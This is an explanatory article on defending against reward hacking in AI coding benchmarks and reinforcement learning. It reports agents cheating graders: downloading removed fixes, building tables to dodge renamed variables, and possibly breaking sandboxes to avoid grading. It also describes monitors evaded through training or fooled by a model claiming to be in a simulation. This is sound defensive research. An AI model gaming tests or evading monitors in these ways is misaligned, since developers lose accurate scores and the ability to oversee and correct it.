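The better procedure is to keep a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the SWE-smith data. Such tests block known exploits but leave others open. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 could still exploit 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the repaired benchmark.

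### Stronger verifiers and better isolation

Another method, weak-to-strong verifier hardening, has one agent attack a grader while another repairs it. The grader runs in its own sandbox. Rajan cites a result in which the method reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

That is a large improvement, but if a policy's attempts to cheat worked 12.1% of the time and carried no penalty, cheating would still earn it more reward on average than honest attempts at any task it solved less often than that. A policy might cheat less successfully than an attacker told to cheat, or more successfully because it can practise.

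Zarov and colleagues assume that an agent may have altered anything inside its sandbox, so they keep the answers elsewhere and add hidden tests only when grading begins. A server outside the sandbox compares the time each important file last changed with a record from the start of the session. An agent can falsify a file's usual modification date, but it can't falsify the time the server checks because it can't set the system clock.

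They also rejected some precautions that would have created new ways to cheat. One was to refuse to grade any program that could not run in a restricted environment. An agent could then have broken that environment on purpose to end its session without a grade.

Agents often found another way to cheat when one was blocked. When Zarov and colleagues removed the fix from the project history, agents downloaded it. When they renamed the variables in the C programs so that stored answers would no longer match, an agent built a table that ignored names. They recommend removing whatever makes the exploit work rather than blocking the particular trick, for example by generating new test programs for every submission.

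### Monitors and penalties

Xiaomi gives confirmed hacks zero reward, which is safer than dropping those attempts, but on hard tasks the monitor still has to catch nearly every hack.

Training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it. Rajan cites a 2025 paper led by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, as evidence that this happens during reinforcement learning. Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments in August 2026 and adapted it to avoid rewarding evasion.

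A monitor can be misled even if no one has trained a model against it. Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts of its own incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

Telling the model not to cheat is easier than any of these measures but less reliable. In Prime Intellect's experiments with hidden words, the smaller model learned to use "silver" after 41 steps when told not to write about metals, compared with 64 steps without that instruction. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have primed the model to use the word. A larger model showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

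Developers may not notice from a model's benchmark scores that any of this has failed. Rajan mentions a preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests harm training, in which the models' performance on new programming problems differed by only 0.20 percentage points.
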